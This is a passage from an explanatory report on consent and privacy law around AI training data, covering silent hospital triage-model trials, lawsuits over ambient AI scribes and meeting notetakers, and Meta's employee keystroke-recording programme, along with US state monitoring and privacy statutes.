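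Suppose an English hospital runs the finished triage model from the earlier example on its own computers while patients are at the desk, and no outsider sees their records. Most of Williams's reasons for treating the Streams comparison as direct care apply here too. But Caldicott's objection is harder to answer, because the staff treating a patient never see a silent model's output, so it cannot help the patient during that visit. The hospital might do better to call the test a local clinical audit, which is plausible if it wants to know how accurate its triage is, but less so if it only wants to know how accurate the model is.

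In either case, the hospital should tell patients at the desk that it is testing a system whose results the staff cannot see. This takes little effort, fits the Caldicott principles and makes it easier to argue that patients could expect the test. The hospital could also let patients object to the test, just as the GMC's older guidance assumed they could object to staff sharing information for their care.

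If engineers use the log to retrain the model, the case for implied consent becomes much weaker, because they are then developing a product, which Williams distinguished from checking a finished one. The hospital would be safer asking for consent or using records that no longer identify anyone. Another route, which the Royal Free did not use, is section 251 of the National Health Service Act 2006. It allows organisations to share confidential patient information without consent in specific circumstances.

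### A silent trial run by a vendor

A vendor that stores the log on its own servers is in much the same position as DeepMind. A contract requiring it to follow the hospital's instructions is useful, but the Royal Free had such a contract and still broke the law. Williams held that a company's purposes when it receives the data are relevant even if it later abandons them. A clause that lets the vendor use the records to improve its other products could therefore weaken the case for implied consent from the first day, even if the vendor never uses them that way.

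The hospital can avoid much of the problem by running the vendor's model on its own computers. If records have to leave the hospital, it should send only those needed for the test, shortly before the test begins. It should also name the company in its notice, since some patients who would accept a test by their own hospital may object to helping a technology company.

Streams had not been trained on the patients' records, so deleting them left no patient information in it. But if a vendor trained a model on the triage log, deleting the log would not undo that training, just as deleting the patient data used to train the Toronto kidney model would not undo its training.

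## AI recording in the consulting room

DeepMind received data that already existed in the hospital's systems, but many American clinics now use AI to record conversations between doctors and patients, which used to leave no complete record. The tool, often called an ambient scribe because it runs in the background, turns the conversation into a draft of the medical note. In November 2025 a patient, Jose Saucedo, sued Sharp HealthCare, a large health system in San Diego, alleging that it had recorded him with such a tool without telling him.

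### From conversation to medical note

Sharp uses a tool made by Abridge, a Pittsburgh company. Sisson's *Does AI belong in the exam room?* describes how the doctor opens a smartphone app and places the phone within range of both speakers. The app sends the recording to Abridge's servers, where software drafts a note. The doctor must check and correct the draft before it enters the patient's record.

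The main attraction of AI recording is that doctors who type less can pay more attention to the patient. In *How Should We Think About Ambient Listening and Transcription Technologies’ Influences*, Gerke and Simon (2025) think these tools could also reduce burnout and improve care. But they warn that the software sometimes adds things nobody said, and that it may make more mistakes with accents that were rare in its training data.

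A doctor using an ambient scribe reads what it produces, but the patient may see only a phone on the desk and not realize that it is recording. If the vendor also uses the recording to improve its models, neither of them sees that use. The doctor's corrections could be especially valuable for training because they show what the software should have written.

It is unclear whether Abridge trains its models on its customers' recordings. In 2020 the company said it had used 10,000 hours of transcribed conversations, stripped of identifying details, from patients who had given informed consent. It did not respond when Sisson asked for comment.

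### The claims against Sharp

Abridge (2025) announced in April that Sharp was introducing the tool across the whole organisation. Saucedo says he learned that a clinic had recorded him only when he read the notes from his July appointment. de Marco (2025), in *Lawsuit claims Sharp HealthCare secretly recorded exam room conversations without patient consent*, reports the main allegations:

- The app captured everything said in the room, including symptoms and diagnoses, and sent the audio to Abridge's servers, where the company's employees could review it.
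- Sharp did not tell patients about the recording or give them a chance to refuse.
- Abridge's software automatically added statements to patients' charts that they "were advised" of the recording and had "consented", even when the patient said this never happened.

When Saucedo contacted the clinic, it apologised, acknowledged the recording and told him the file could stay on the vendor's servers for about a month, according to the lawsuit. By the complaint's estimate, Sharp may have recorded more than 100,000 patients. The lawsuit seeks damages, corrections to the medical records and an order to stop using the tool without proper consent. It does not challenge use of the tool when patients agree, according to Health Exec's *Lawsuit claims clinic used AI to record patient conversations without consent*.

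The allegation about the charts is the most troubling. If a doctor forgets to ask for consent, an auditor can normally see that the chart does not mention it. But if software writes in every chart that the patient consented, the auditor will conclude that the doctors always ask.

The audio might show what happened when the doctor asked for consent, at least if the recording started before then. But the vendor may delete it within weeks, and patients may have no right to hear it. AMA's *Patients don't have right to ambient AI recordings, court says* reports that a Washington judge compared such audio to a doctor's handwritten notes. That ruling does not bind California courts, and a patient who sues there can also demand evidence that the hospital still holds.

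Sharp told Sisson that patient safety and privacy were its top priorities, but that it could not comment on pending litigation. No ruling in the case appears to have been reported as of early December 2026, so the claims about secret recording and false consent remain allegations.

Patients have brought similar claims against other health systems that use Abridge. TechTarget reports on an April 2026 lawsuit against Sutter Health and MemorialCare, both in California. The three patients named in that *Class Complaint and Demand for Jury Trial* (2026) say they discussed sensitive medical information and reasonably expected it to stay confidential. *Wiretapping class action targets AI in the doctor's office* (O'Brien, 2026) describes a Pittsburgh class action alleging that health-care providers' use of AI violates Pennsylvania's wiretapping law.

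A suit against Dayton Children's Hospital in Ohio more directly concerns AI training. Van Alstin (2026), in *Children's hospital sued for allegedly sharing patient conversations to train AI model*, reports allegations that Abridge used families' conversations to improve its products and that the hospital did not always tell parents this when asking for their consent. The parent who brought the case says nobody mentioned the tool at all. The hospital strongly disputes the allegations. If they are true, some parents who agreed to a note-taking tool were unknowingly helping to develop a commercial product.

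### Whose consent the law requires

The federal Wiretap Act generally allows someone to record a conversation if one party to it consents (Bleicher and Landis, 2026, *The Call is Coming from Inside the AI as Wiretap Claims Multiply*). A doctor who switches on the app is a party to the consultation, so the doctor's own consent would normally be enough, unless the purpose of the recording is to commit a separate crime or tort (a civil wrong, such as invasion of privacy).

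In *US v. Hollern*, which Gerke and Simon describe, a court convicted a chiropractor under this act even though his patients had signed forms allowing him to record them for medical purposes. He used the recordings to coach other chiropractors in persuading patients to accept long courses of treatment, preferably paid for in advance.

The case suggests that consent to a recording does not cover every later use of it. A patient who lets a tool write her notes has not clearly agreed to let a company build products from the conversation. But a court might well treat improving software differently from teaching high-pressure sales, since it is a more respectable aim.

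California's rules are stricter. Three sections of the California Invasion of Privacy Act appear in most of the AI cases:

- Section 631 prohibits the unauthorised interception of communications in transit.
- Section 632 prohibits recording or eavesdropping on a confidential conversation without the consent of everyone taking part.
- Section 632.7 prohibits recording certain mobile and cordless phone calls without everyone's consent, even if the call is not confidential.

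Section 632 fits a secretly recorded consultation best. Because it prohibits the recording itself, patients should not have to prove that anyone misused the audio or even listened to it. It also protects a daughter who explains her father's symptoms to the doctor. Although she is not the patient, she is a party to the conversation, so the hospital needs her consent too.

The penalties give hospitals a strong reason to ask patients for consent. Sisson reports that, according to the suit against Sharp, the state penal code allows damages of $5,000 per violation. One violation for each of 100,000 patients would come to $500 million.

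### When a vendor counts as an eavesdropper

Claims under section 631 often depend on whether the vendor is an outsider to the conversation. The manufacturer of a doctor's tape recorder is not eavesdropping, but a vendor that receives the audio and can use it for its own business is more like an outsider listening in.

In February 2025, a federal court in northern California refused to dismiss a claim under the California Invasion of Privacy Act in *Ambriz v. Google*, a case about AI in customer-service calls. Goodwin's *AI Voice Products Subject to California Invasion of Privacy Claims* (2025) explains that the court treated a vendor as a third party if the vendor has the "capability" to use the data for its own benefit. Plaintiffs who rely on this test do not have to show that the vendor actually used the data.

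Later that year, a judge in the same district applied the test to a case about a phone order for pizza. Eliza Taylor alleged that she called a Domino's in California and gave her name, address and card details to someone she believed was an employee. She had instead reached an AI system run by ConverseNow, which she said used customers' calls to improve its services. The judge let her claims under sections 631 and 632 proceed, according to Wilson Sonsini's *U.S. Federal Court Allows CIPA Class Action Against AI Customer Service Provider* (2025).

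Neither ruling found that a company had broken the law. When a defendant asks a court to dismiss a case at the outset, the judge assumes that the plaintiff's factual allegations are true and decides only whether they would support a legal claim.

Federal law may offer patients less protection. Holland & Knight (2026) reports that in January a court in Illinois dismissed a federal wiretap claim against Heartland Dental and RingCentral, the company that ran its phone platform. The firm also describes a contrary decision in *Valencia v. Invoca*, where a court let a claim proceed over undisclosed AI analysis of conversations, including software that detected callers' emotions.

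Under the capability test, a vendor's statement that it does not train on consultations may not protect it if its contract and systems would allow such training. A hospital that wants its scribe to count as a mere tool should therefore make sure the vendor cannot use the audio for anything except writing the note.

### Otter.ai and meetings at work

Employees have raised a similar complaint about meetings. In August 2025 Justin Brewer, a Californian, sued Otter.ai, whose software transcribes video meetings. According to LAist, Brewer claims that Otter does not by default ask everyone present for permission to record, and does not tell them that it uses the recordings to improve its AI. He also says the software secretly recorded a confidential conversation.

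With tools like this, the host usually turns on the notetaker. According to Morrison Foerster's *Wiretapping Theories Reach AI Notetakers*, other participants may see a notice, depending on the platform and its settings, and only some tools let everyone pause the transcription. An employee who objects may therefore have to interrupt a meeting that her manager is running.

Otter argues that it merely provides a service at the host's direction. It also argues that the plaintiffs showed no injury because they did not plausibly allege that they disclosed anything private, according to MLex's *Otter.ai files reply in support of dismissing US privacy claims* (2026).

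In August 2026 Judge Eumi Lee let the main claims against Otter.ai proceed. MLex's *US judge allows core privacy claims against Otter.ai to proceed* (2026) reports that she found recording, transcribing and keeping private conversations without consent to be a plausible injury in itself. The surviving claims rest on federal wiretap law, California's privacy act and an Illinois law on biometric data, here people's voices. According to Baird Holm's *Core Privacy Claims Against AI Note Taking Platform Survive Dismissal* (2026), the plaintiffs' allegation that Otter used conversations to develop its own machine-learning models was important to the ruling. If the allegation is true, it is harder for Otter to argue that it was only working for the host.

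Lee dismissed the computer hacking claims and several narrower privacy claims, but allowed the plaintiffs to amend them. Some plaintiffs had not shown that they could reasonably expect privacy, according to *Some Claims Dismissed In Class Action Case Against Otter.ai Over Privacy Concerns* (Mealey's, 2026). Many employees could face that difficulty, because a routine meeting of twenty people is not obviously confidential in the way a medical consultation is. The case still appears to be pending in late 2026, with no decision on whether Otter broke the law.

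A newer suit concerns Granola, a notetaker that records through the user's own computer and so does not appear among the meeting's participants. According to *The Wave Continues to Build* (Saladrigas, Farley and Lewis, 2026), the complaint quotes the company's website as promising that "Other people in the room won't know it's there". Granola can notify people, for example with a message in the meeting chat, but the complaint alleges that customers have to switch this on. It also alleges that on some subscription plans Granola uses anonymised meeting data to improve its models unless the customer opts out, a choice that others in the meeting do not have.

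The Granola complaint argues that the federal one-party consent rule doesn't protect the company, because its violations of California law are a separate wrong that cancels the user's consent. If courts accept this argument, the federal rule will protect few vendors in states that require everyone's consent to recording.

### What doctors have to tell patients

Gerke and Simon conclude that doctors probably have no general duty under the legal doctrine of informed consent to disclose their use of an ambient scribe. The doctrine mainly covers the risks of a proposed treatment, and a scribe is not a treatment and plays no part in choosing one. The American Medical Association's ethics code, as Gerke and Simon quote it, also describes informed consent as agreement to "a specific medical intervention".

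They think the ethical duty is broader, because patients may have good reasons to care about a recording that does not affect their treatment. In their invented case, a patient called XY wants to ask a new doctor about cannabis and psychedelic mushrooms without being recorded. XY has already declined recording on a form stating that refusing would not affect care. At the visit, a medical assistant says that most patients consent. The doctor says, "I rely on this technology to do my documentation", and asks whether XY has a specific concern. XY gives in and never asks about the drugs.

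When a patient refuses an AI scribe, someone has to write the note by hand, so consent is harder to keep free of pressure than in a silent trial, where refusing creates no extra work for the doctor. Gerke and Simon recommend that clinics plan an alternative for patients who refuse. They also suggest a short video on the benefits and privacy risks, with staff available to answer questions. Their article is a commentary in the American Medical Association's ethics journal, not the association's policy.

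UC San Diego Health told Sisson that it requires written consent every year and spoken consent at each visit, from the patient and everyone else in the room. Rady Children's Hospital requires clinicians to obtain consent in its pilot, and Kaiser Permanente says its care teams should ask patients and anyone accompanying them. A rushed clinic may not always follow these stated policies. Given what Saucedo alleges, it would be useful to check compliance by asking patients as well as reading their charts.

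### Posters and admission papers

A sign disclosing the recording has some legal value. Paul Hastings' *AI Transcription Tools* cites a 2023 decision, *Rojas v. HSBC*, in which a California appeal court rejected claims because the plaintiff had implicitly consented to call recording. By analogy, a hospital could argue that a patient who reads a clear sign and carries on talking has accepted the recording, though this argument is much weaker if she never read the sign.

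The notice also has to describe what happens to the recording. In *Thompson v. SoundHound AI*, a woman who phoned a Chipotle restaurant admits hearing that the call "will be recorded". She argues that this did not disclose that an outside AI company was receiving her words and using them for its own purposes. A court has yet to decide whether she is right, but her argument is convincing as a description of what she knew.

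Abridge's suggested wording for doctors has a similar gap. The doctor tells the patient that a tool will record the conversation to help write the note, then asks, "Is that okay with you?" This is better than a poster because the patient can say no. But the wording doesn't mention that the audio goes to an outside company, or what the company may do with it. A hospital might worry that adding these details would lead more patients to refuse, and fuller disclosure does tend to lower consent rates. If patients refuse because they object to their recordings being used to train AI, the hospital has learned that their agreement to note-taking would not have covered training.

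Asking for consent in a clause in admission papers is worse than asking aloud, because a patient can sign the papers without noticing the clause. It has the same weaknesses as the "front-door consent" that Spector-Bagdady and London criticised. Sara Geoghegan of the Electronic Privacy Information Center, an American campaign group, told Sisson that clinics should ask for consent to recording separately from other paperwork and more than once, and should let patients change their minds. Gerke and Simon add that a broad form written to shield a hospital from wiretap claims could make patients less willing to speak openly.

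Written consent forms are still useful. According to the suit against Sharp, California's medical confidentiality law requires written authorisation before a provider shares identifiable medical information with outside companies. If the court agrees, spoken consent would not be enough for some uses. A sensible arrangement would be for clinics to ask patients aloud before each recording and to use a short, separate form for sharing the information, with an optional box for consent to AI training.

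### The same words, typed or recorded

Suppose a patient's daughter tells the triage nurse that her father drinks heavily. The nurse types this into the note, and seconds later it is read by a silent model, whose output nobody on the shift sees. Under US research rules, the hospital may be able to do this without asking the daughter or her father. If the hospital puts a microphone on the desk and gives the same model the audio, California law may require consent from the daughter, her father and the nurse. The hospital may learn the same fact either way.

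Wiretap law protects the conversation itself, so it applies as soon as someone captures it, while the rules on medical records assume a record already exists and regulate who may see it and why. HIPAA, for instance, lets a hospital share patient information with a company that provides services for it, and does not apply to information once the hospital has properly removed the identifying details.

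There are good reasons to treat speech more strictly. A nurse leaves most of a conversation out of the note, but a microphone records all of it, including a quarrel between relatives or a question the patient regrets asking. A voice can identify someone even after software has removed her name from the transcript. People who know they are being recorded may also hold back, as XY did, so recording can affect a patient's care even if the AI doesn't influence treatment.

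Reading a chart can still do harm, since a model like the Wisconsin opioid screener can label a patient without recording a word. If a patient objects to a company building products from her illness, it hardly matters whether the company received audio or text. A hospital should ask for her consent before either is used for training, even though wiretap law may require consent only for recording.

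The legal boundary is also less clear than in the example, because section 631 covers communications in transit as well as speech. If a patient types her symptoms into a vendor's check-in tablet, a court might ask whether the vendor intercepted a message meant for the hospital. Keystroke recording, which Meta has used on its employees' computers, raises a similar problem. People who sue over software that reads their text must also show an injury. In July 2026 a court dismissed *Thele v. Google*, a complaint about Google's Gemini AI in email, chat and video meetings. According to Bleicher and Landis, the plaintiffs had not identified any personal information that Gemini accessed. The plaintiffs have since amended their complaint.

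A hospital that wants to add audio to a silent triage trial should therefore not assume that an ethics committee's waiver is enough. The waiver removes a requirement of the research rules but probably does not excuse a breach of state recording law. The hospital could have the nurse ask everyone at the desk for consent before switching on the microphone, and leave it off when a patient is unconscious or a relative objects. The trial would then provide little evidence about the use of audio with the sickest patients.

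## Meta's recording of employees' computer use

In April 2026, Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, told staff in the United States that it was installing software on their work computers to record their keystrokes, clicks and mouse movements and take occasional screenshots. Meta called the software the Model Capability Initiative (MCI) and said it was recording employees only to train AI. Clinics that use ambient scribes, by contrast, record conversations mainly to produce medical notes.

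Allwork.Space's *Meta To Track Employee Keystrokes, Mouse Movements To Train AI Models* (2026), which carries a Reuters report, describes the internal memos. In one, a research scientist wrote that employees could help Meta's models "simply by doing their daily work". A day earlier, Meta's chief technology officer, Andrew Bosworth, had said the company was aiming for AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) that would "primarily do the work" while employees directed and reviewed them.

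Meta told its employees about the recording but did not ask for their consent. When one of them asked about opting out, Bosworth replied, "No there is no opt out on your work provided laptop", according to Platformer's *The week that Meta employees became training data*.

### What an agent can learn from a click

Meta said in its announcement that AI models were good at research and coding but still struggled with basic computer use, such as choosing from dropdown menus and using keyboard shortcuts. The internet has a lot of finished office work but few records of the small actions that produced it. Alexandr Wang, who now leads Meta's superintelligence team, said in 2024 that a lack of data was the biggest obstacle to many of the abilities AI developers wanted.

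Meta has not explained how it used the recordings. A common way to train an agent on data like this resembles training on the triage log:

1. The software records what is on an employee's screen, such as a half-completed expenses form.
2. It records what the employee does next, such as opening a menu and choosing "Travel".
3. Training software adjusts the model until it can predict the action from the screen.
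4. Given a new screen, the trained agent predicts an action, carries it out, looks at the result and repeats the process.

A recorded click is of little use for training a model without a record of what was on the screen at that point. Meta's spokesperson Dave Arnold said the programme focused on how people interact with computers and not on what their screens show. That may accurately describe Meta's aim, but an agent can hardly learn those interactions without some of the screen content.

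Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, gave a further reason in leaked audio from a company meeting. He said that AI models "learn from watching really smart people do things", and that Meta's employees were on average significantly more intelligent than the contractors it could hire to produce such data. The monitored software included Gmail, Google's chat service and the code editor VSCode, according to *Leaked Audio Reveals Why Meta Tracked Employees Before Layoffs* (Harvey, 2026).

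Zuckerberg's explanation fits poorly with the announcement. Contractors can open dropdown menus as well as highly skilled engineers can. Recording the engineers makes more sense if the models are also meant to learn how those engineers decide what to do, which is the expertise capture that Ekelhart and colleagues describe. A Meta employee who analysed the software's log files similarly wrote that the data could support "a complete behavioral model of how a knowledge worker does their job". Arnold called her post's conclusions "fundamentally inaccurate" but would not answer questions about its claims.

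The few known cases don't show how many other employers collect their staff's work to train AI, and they differ from Meta's. Roytburg (2026), in *Meta will start tracking employees' screens and keystrokes to train AI tools*, notes reports that OpenAI was asking contractors to upload real presentations and spreadsheets from earlier jobs, after removing confidential material. Those contractors could choose which files to send, though their former employers may not have agreed. The company mentioned near the start of this report, whose customer support assistant learned from its most successful workers, is a closer match. Platformer plausibly predicts that more companies will install software like Meta's because AI developers have already used most of the easily available human writing.

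### From no opt-out to suspension

Employees soon learned that the software collected more than they had expected. It took data from more than 200 apps and websites, according to Allwork.Space's *Meta's AI Click-Tracking Tool Collects More Employee Data Than Initially Disclosed* (2026). TechTarget's *Meta's AI training with keystrokes* lists Google, LinkedIn and Wikipedia among them. Some people working from home found it used up their monthly internet allowance within days.

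A petition against the programme had more than 1,500 signatures by early June, according to MyJoyOnline, and later more than 1,800. Meta had said its planned layoffs of about 8,000 people would cut a tenth of its workforce, so the signatories were a little over 2% of all employees. They must have been a larger share of the American staff, the only people whose computers Meta recorded. Signing was risky when Meta was about to cut jobs, so the low percentage doesn't show that everyone else was content.

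In June Stephane Kasriel, a vice president in Meta's AI unit, announced concessions that let employees pause the recording for up to 30 minutes at a time and request exemptions, according to RTÉ's *Meta scales back plan for internal mouse-tracking tech, citing staff concerns*. Kasriel wrote that Meta remained confident in its original privacy protections but had heard employees' concerns about personal data, battery life and control. DIGIT reports that remote workers with bandwidth problems were among those who could ask for an exemption. A request is weaker than an opt-out because the company can refuse it. The organisers of the petition still wanted Meta to scrap the programme.

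On 22 June a Meta engineer warned colleagues that anyone in the company could open data the programme had collected. WIRED's *Meta Exposed Data Internally From Its Controversial Employee-Tracking Program* reports that the exposure covered 45,000 tables in Hive, a system for storing and searching very large datasets. The tables included private conversations and information about staff performance. One employee also reported seeing personal tax and medical records, according to Quartz (2026). Meta rated the incident 2 on a scale from 0 (most serious) to 5.

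Meta said it had no indication that employees had improperly accessed the data, and suspended the programme while it investigated. It told the press before it told its staff, according to WIRED's *Meta Pauses Employee-Tracking Program Following Internal Data Leak*. Bosworth acknowledged that the programme had not met the standards set out in its privacy review.

The programme remained suspended in mid-September. Business Standard's *Meta tried to turn employee activity into AI data. The plan backfired* (2026) reports that Meta had not cancelled it permanently but indicated that participation would be optional if it returned. Meta had still not said whether it had trained any models on the recordings.

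### What employees could do because they knew

Disclosure gave Meta's employees some ways to protect themselves. They could keep personal email off their work laptops, as Bosworth suggested, ask which websites the software covered, and inspect its log files. The month before the exposure, the petition warned of possible breaches. Without the April announcement, employees with high internet bills might have suspected a software fault, and staff would not have known there was a programme to petition against.

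Disclosure probably also contributed to the concessions, though Meta had other reasons to make them, including complaints about battery life. The suspension followed the security failure, so the petition alone does not explain it.

But Meta's disclosure was incomplete. The log analysis, which other employees replicated, found that MCI ran as an addition to the company's existing data security software. Through that software, MCI could access code changes, web addresses, and anything an employee copied and pasted, and could detect when the computer was asleep. The analysis also found that MCI stored this information unencrypted. Her post later disappeared, and Meta would not say whether the company had removed it.

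Meta may also have begun recording before it announced the programme. Business Standard reports that Meta launched the programme inside its AI unit earlier in the year and announced it to employees in April. The people in that unit may have known about it from the start, but if they did not, Meta's disclosure came too late for them.

### Passwords and private messages

Keystroke recording can capture a password as someone types it, even if the screen shows only dots. Employees also feared that the software would record credit card numbers and immigration documents. Meta said safeguards protected "sensitive content" but did not specify which kinds of data it excluded.

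The pause button helps only when an employee knows something private is coming. She can pause the recording before booking a medical appointment, but she can't predict when a colleague will message her about a miscarriage. If she forgets to pause, she may have no remedy afterwards, since Meta told employees it would separate the data from their identities so that nobody could look up or delete one person's records.

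Removing names is normally a sensible protection because it makes a particular employee harder for a manager to search for. It was also Meta's reason for not offering deletion. But it protects people less than it appears to, because a screenshot of a tax form shows a name even if the file isn't labeled with one. A better design would filter out private material on the employee's own computer and let her review the recording before sending it. Reviewing would take time and people would sometimes miss things, but they could correct a mistake before a model trained on it.

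### Other people on the screen

Meta installed the software only on American employees' computers, but the software also captured emails and direct messages that colleagues in other countries sent to them. Although the company told its non-US employees about this, they could not pause the recording on their American colleagues' computers. Privacy campaigners questioned whether European law allowed the recording.

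People outside Meta were in a weaker position than employees because they would not see a memo in an internal channel. The software could observe Gmail, so a friend's email to an employee's personal account might become part of the training data. The software might also capture a Facebook user's messages if an engineer had them on screen while investigating a complaint. A former employee told WIRED that workers had raised concerns about customers' data as well as their own.

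The employee's consent would not solve this problem because, as with the daughter at the triage desk, one person cannot consent on behalf of everyone whose words appear in a recording. Meta could have limited the programme to apps that rarely show other people's information, or created practice accounts with invented messages. Practice accounts would give less realistic examples of work but would be adequate for teaching a model to use menus.

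### Training a replacement

Two days after news of the programme broke, Meta confirmed that it would lay off about 8,000 people and leave 6,000 open jobs unfilled. Many employees already feared that the agents learning from them would eventually do their work. Bosworth's memo gave them reason to fear this, because it described agents doing most of the work while people supervised.

Like the triage hospital, Meta pays for the work and provides the equipment, so it has a reasonable case for studying how employees use its computers. An agent that fills in forms could also spare people tedious work. But Meta was asking employees to contribute to something that might make them less valuable to the company, and in the reported announcements it offered them no extra pay or job protection.

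A right to refuse would protect employees' privacy better than their jobs. An employee who refuses can keep her passwords out of the dataset, but if thousands of her colleagues take part, Meta can still train an agent that does her job. Her risk of replacement is the same whether or not she contributes, so she has little reason to refuse, even if all employees would be better off refusing together. Collective bargaining would help more, because a group can negotiate over pay, retraining or limits on what the agents may do.

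### The layoff lawsuit

When Meta announced the programme, its spokesperson Andy Stone said the company would use the data only to train models, not to assess performance. Twenty-six employees affected by the layoffs sued Meta in a federal court in California in July 2026. According to Fortune (2026), they claim that Meta used AI to choose whom to dismiss and disproportionately selected people on medical, parental or family leave.

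HCAMag's *Meta sued for AI-driven layoffs targeting employees on protected leave* reports that the alleged inputs included keystroke and activity data, algorithmic rankings and how much employees used AI tools. Someone on leave produces few keystrokes, so a system that did not account for leave would score them badly. Meta denies the allegations and says people made the decisions. The reported claims do not establish that the keystroke data came from MCI, since a large company may monitor its computers in other ways.

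In July, Judge William Orrick refused to temporarily block the layoffs. Manatt's *Employees Sue Meta Over Alleged AI-Selected Termination* reports that he found "serious questions" about the merits but no proof of irreparable harm at that stage. By late August, he was not persuaded that the plaintiffs were likely to succeed and thought their claims were probably better suited to arbitration, according to Miller (2026), in *US judge skeptical of Meta workers' AI layoff claims, points to arbitration*.

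Carlton Fields' *Lawsuit Challenges Meta's Use of Artificial Intelligence to Make Layoff Decisions* points out that Meta's employment contracts require individual arbitration, which is confidential. So other employees may never learn what data Meta used. Employees also can't check for themselves whether Meta keeps a promise to use recordings only for training, so any such promise needs technical limits on who can open the data and an outside auditor to test those limits.

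### Three state laws on monitoring notice

US federal law does not generally require employers to give notice of computer monitoring, though wiretap law limits the interception of communications. New York, Connecticut and Delaware require notice but not consent, under statutes that predate Meta's programme.

| State | Who must receive notice | Form of notice | Maximum civil penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
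| New York | Employees of private employers, when hired | Written or electronic notice that the employee acknowledges, plus a posted notice | $500 for a first offence, $1,000 for a second, $3,000 for each later one |
| Connecticut | Employees whom the monitoring may affect, including public employees | Written notice of the types of monitoring; a posted notice is enough | Same as New York |
| Delaware | Employees whose phone, email or internet use the employer monitors, including public employees | A one-time notice that the employee acknowledges, or an electronic notice on each day of use | $100 per violation |

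Connecticut's law covers employees' activities as well as their communications, so it could apply to typing in a program that never connects to the internet. But it defines monitoring as collecting information on the employer's premises, so it is unclear whether the law applies to people working from home. The law also lets an employer skip the notice when it reasonably suspects certain misconduct and expects monitoring to produce evidence. An employer that records everyone to train a model could not easily use that exception.

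Delaware's daily notice might be the most useful of these options because it reminds employees each morning that they are being recorded, whereas they may have forgotten a form they acknowledged years ago. But employers can choose the one-time form instead, and most would presumably find that easier.

### New York's law applied to AI training

Section 52-c of New York's Civil Rights Law took effect in May 2022. Whether it covers a programme like Meta's depends on several elements.

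The law applies to any employer with a place of business in New York, whether an individual, corporation, partnership, firm or association. It covers Meta, which has offices in New York City, and would also cover a private hospital. The state and its political subdivisions are exempt, so a nurse at a county hospital might have no right to notice under this law.

The law applies only if the employer monitors or otherwise intercepts phone conversations, email, other transmissions, or internet access or use. Recording what an employee types in Gmail or clicks on a website clearly qualifies. Recording her work in a program that runs only on her laptop is a harder case. But software that covers more than 200 apps and websites will almost certainly record some activity that the law covers.

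The better reading of the statute is that recording for AI training counts as "monitoring", though a court could disagree. The statute describes the activity and the technology without requiring any particular motive, and "otherwise intercepts" widens it further. A company could argue that "monitoring" covers supervising people but not collecting examples for a model, but the statute does not define the word that way.

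The law exempts processes, such as spam filters, that manage the type or volume of email, voicemail or internet use, if they do not target a particular individual and serve solely to maintain or protect the computer system. Meta's programme did not single out individuals, but training AI is not system maintenance. Even if Meta's existing security software qualified for the exemption, adding a training tool would mean that the combined system no longer served solely to protect the computers.

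The law requires the employer to tell new employees in advance that their phone, email and internet use may be subject to monitoring "at any and all times and by any lawful means". The notice doesn't have to mention AI, screenshots, who will receive the data or how long the employer will keep it. An engineer who acknowledged a standard notice in 2023 has therefore probably received all the individual notice the law requires for a training programme launched in 2026. Meta's April memo had gaps, but it contained more information for employees than the standard wording does.

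The employee's acknowledgement confirms that she received the notice, not that she consents to the monitoring. The statute gives her no right to refuse the monitoring, and it does not require any notice to the people who write to her.

The state's attorney general enforces the law, which does not expressly let employees sue. The maximum penalty of $3,000 for a repeat offence would hardly influence a company that planned to spend up to $135 billion in 2026, unless a court counted each employee as a separate offence.

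The law would probably require a private New York hospital to tell its triage nurses that it may monitor their computer use. It would not require the hospital to tell them that a vendor is training a model on their decisions, which is the fact most likely to matter to them.

### California's privacy law

California law requires more specific information. The California Consumer Privacy Act (CCPA) has applied in full to employees since January 2023. It covers businesses above certain size thresholds, which Meta easily exceeds, but generally not nonprofit hospitals.

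A business must give notice at or before collection. The notice must list the categories of personal information, the purposes for collecting each one, and how long the business will keep each one or how it will decide how long. A general warning about monitoring is not enough if the purpose is to train AI. An employer that already records keystrokes for security would also have to tell employees before using those records for a new, incompatible purpose.

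The Act also requires collection to be reasonably necessary and proportionate to its purpose. Under its regulations, a business needs consent for uses that people would not reasonably expect and that are not compatible with another disclosed purpose. An employee could argue that nobody expects her personal Gmail messages to train a model. Meta could reply that she did expect it after April, because it had told her. The regulations take clear disclosure into account, so a detailed notice can weaken an employee's claim that the employer needed her consent. A staff handbook can similarly weaken a nurse's claim to be a research subject.

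Employees can ask to see, correct and delete their personal information, with some exceptions, and the business may not retaliate against them for asking. They have no general right to stop their employer from collecting it. These rights don't cover data that the business has properly de-identified. Meta might argue that its data qualifies, since it has said it could not look up individuals' records. That argument would be hard to defend for tables containing private conversations or, if the employee's account is right, for medical and tax records.

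State authorities can impose fines of more than $2,500 per violation, and higher ones for intentional violations. Employees can sue under the Act only over certain data breaches. The exposure at Meta might not qualify, because leaving files where the wrong people could open them is not enough to support such a claim.

Newer regulations, in force since January 2026, require a business to document a risk assessment before it begins certain kinds of processing. These include most processing of sensitive information, such as health data, immigration status and the contents of private messages. The business must weigh the benefits of the processing against the risks to privacy. This could improve a programme's design before the recording starts, but employees have no right to read the assessment, and Meta's experience shows that a privacy review works only if engineers follow it.

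### The right to object together

The National Labor Relations Act, a federal law, gives most private-sector employees the right to act together over working conditions, even without a union. Meta's protesters cited the Act in their petition and in flyers, RTÉ reports. An employer generally may not punish employees for such a petition, but the Act does not protect supervisors, who might include many of Meta's managers.

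The Act gives the signatories no veto. If employees have a recognised union, their employer must bargain with it over working conditions, and in *Colgate-Palmolive* (1997) the National Labor Relations Board held that this includes hidden workplace cameras. The same reasoning would probably apply to keystroke recording. A union could demand a pause button, deletion rights or a share of the savings. Without a union, Meta could listen to the signatories and continue recording. Some of its British employees have started a union drive, although the software was not installed on their computers.

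Recording can also discourage people from organising. If the software captures workplace chats, it may record employees discussing the petition, and they may stay quiet even if no manager reads the messages. In a 2022 memo, the Board's general counsel, Jennifer Abruzzo, proposed treating intrusive monitoring as presumptively unlawful if it would tend to deter a reasonable employee from protected activity. William Cowen, then acting general counsel, withdrew the memo in February 2025. Employees still have the right to organise, but they have less reason to expect the Board's lawyers to pursue such a case.

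### New laws and bills, 2025–2026

Most recent state measures concern AI that makes decisions about workers, rather than AI that learns from them. California regulations have applied the state's anti-discrimination law to automated decision systems since October 2025. Since January 2026, Illinois has required employers to tell workers when they use AI in decisions such as hiring and dismissal. These rules are relevant to the allegations in the layoff lawsuit, but not to a programme that only trains a model.

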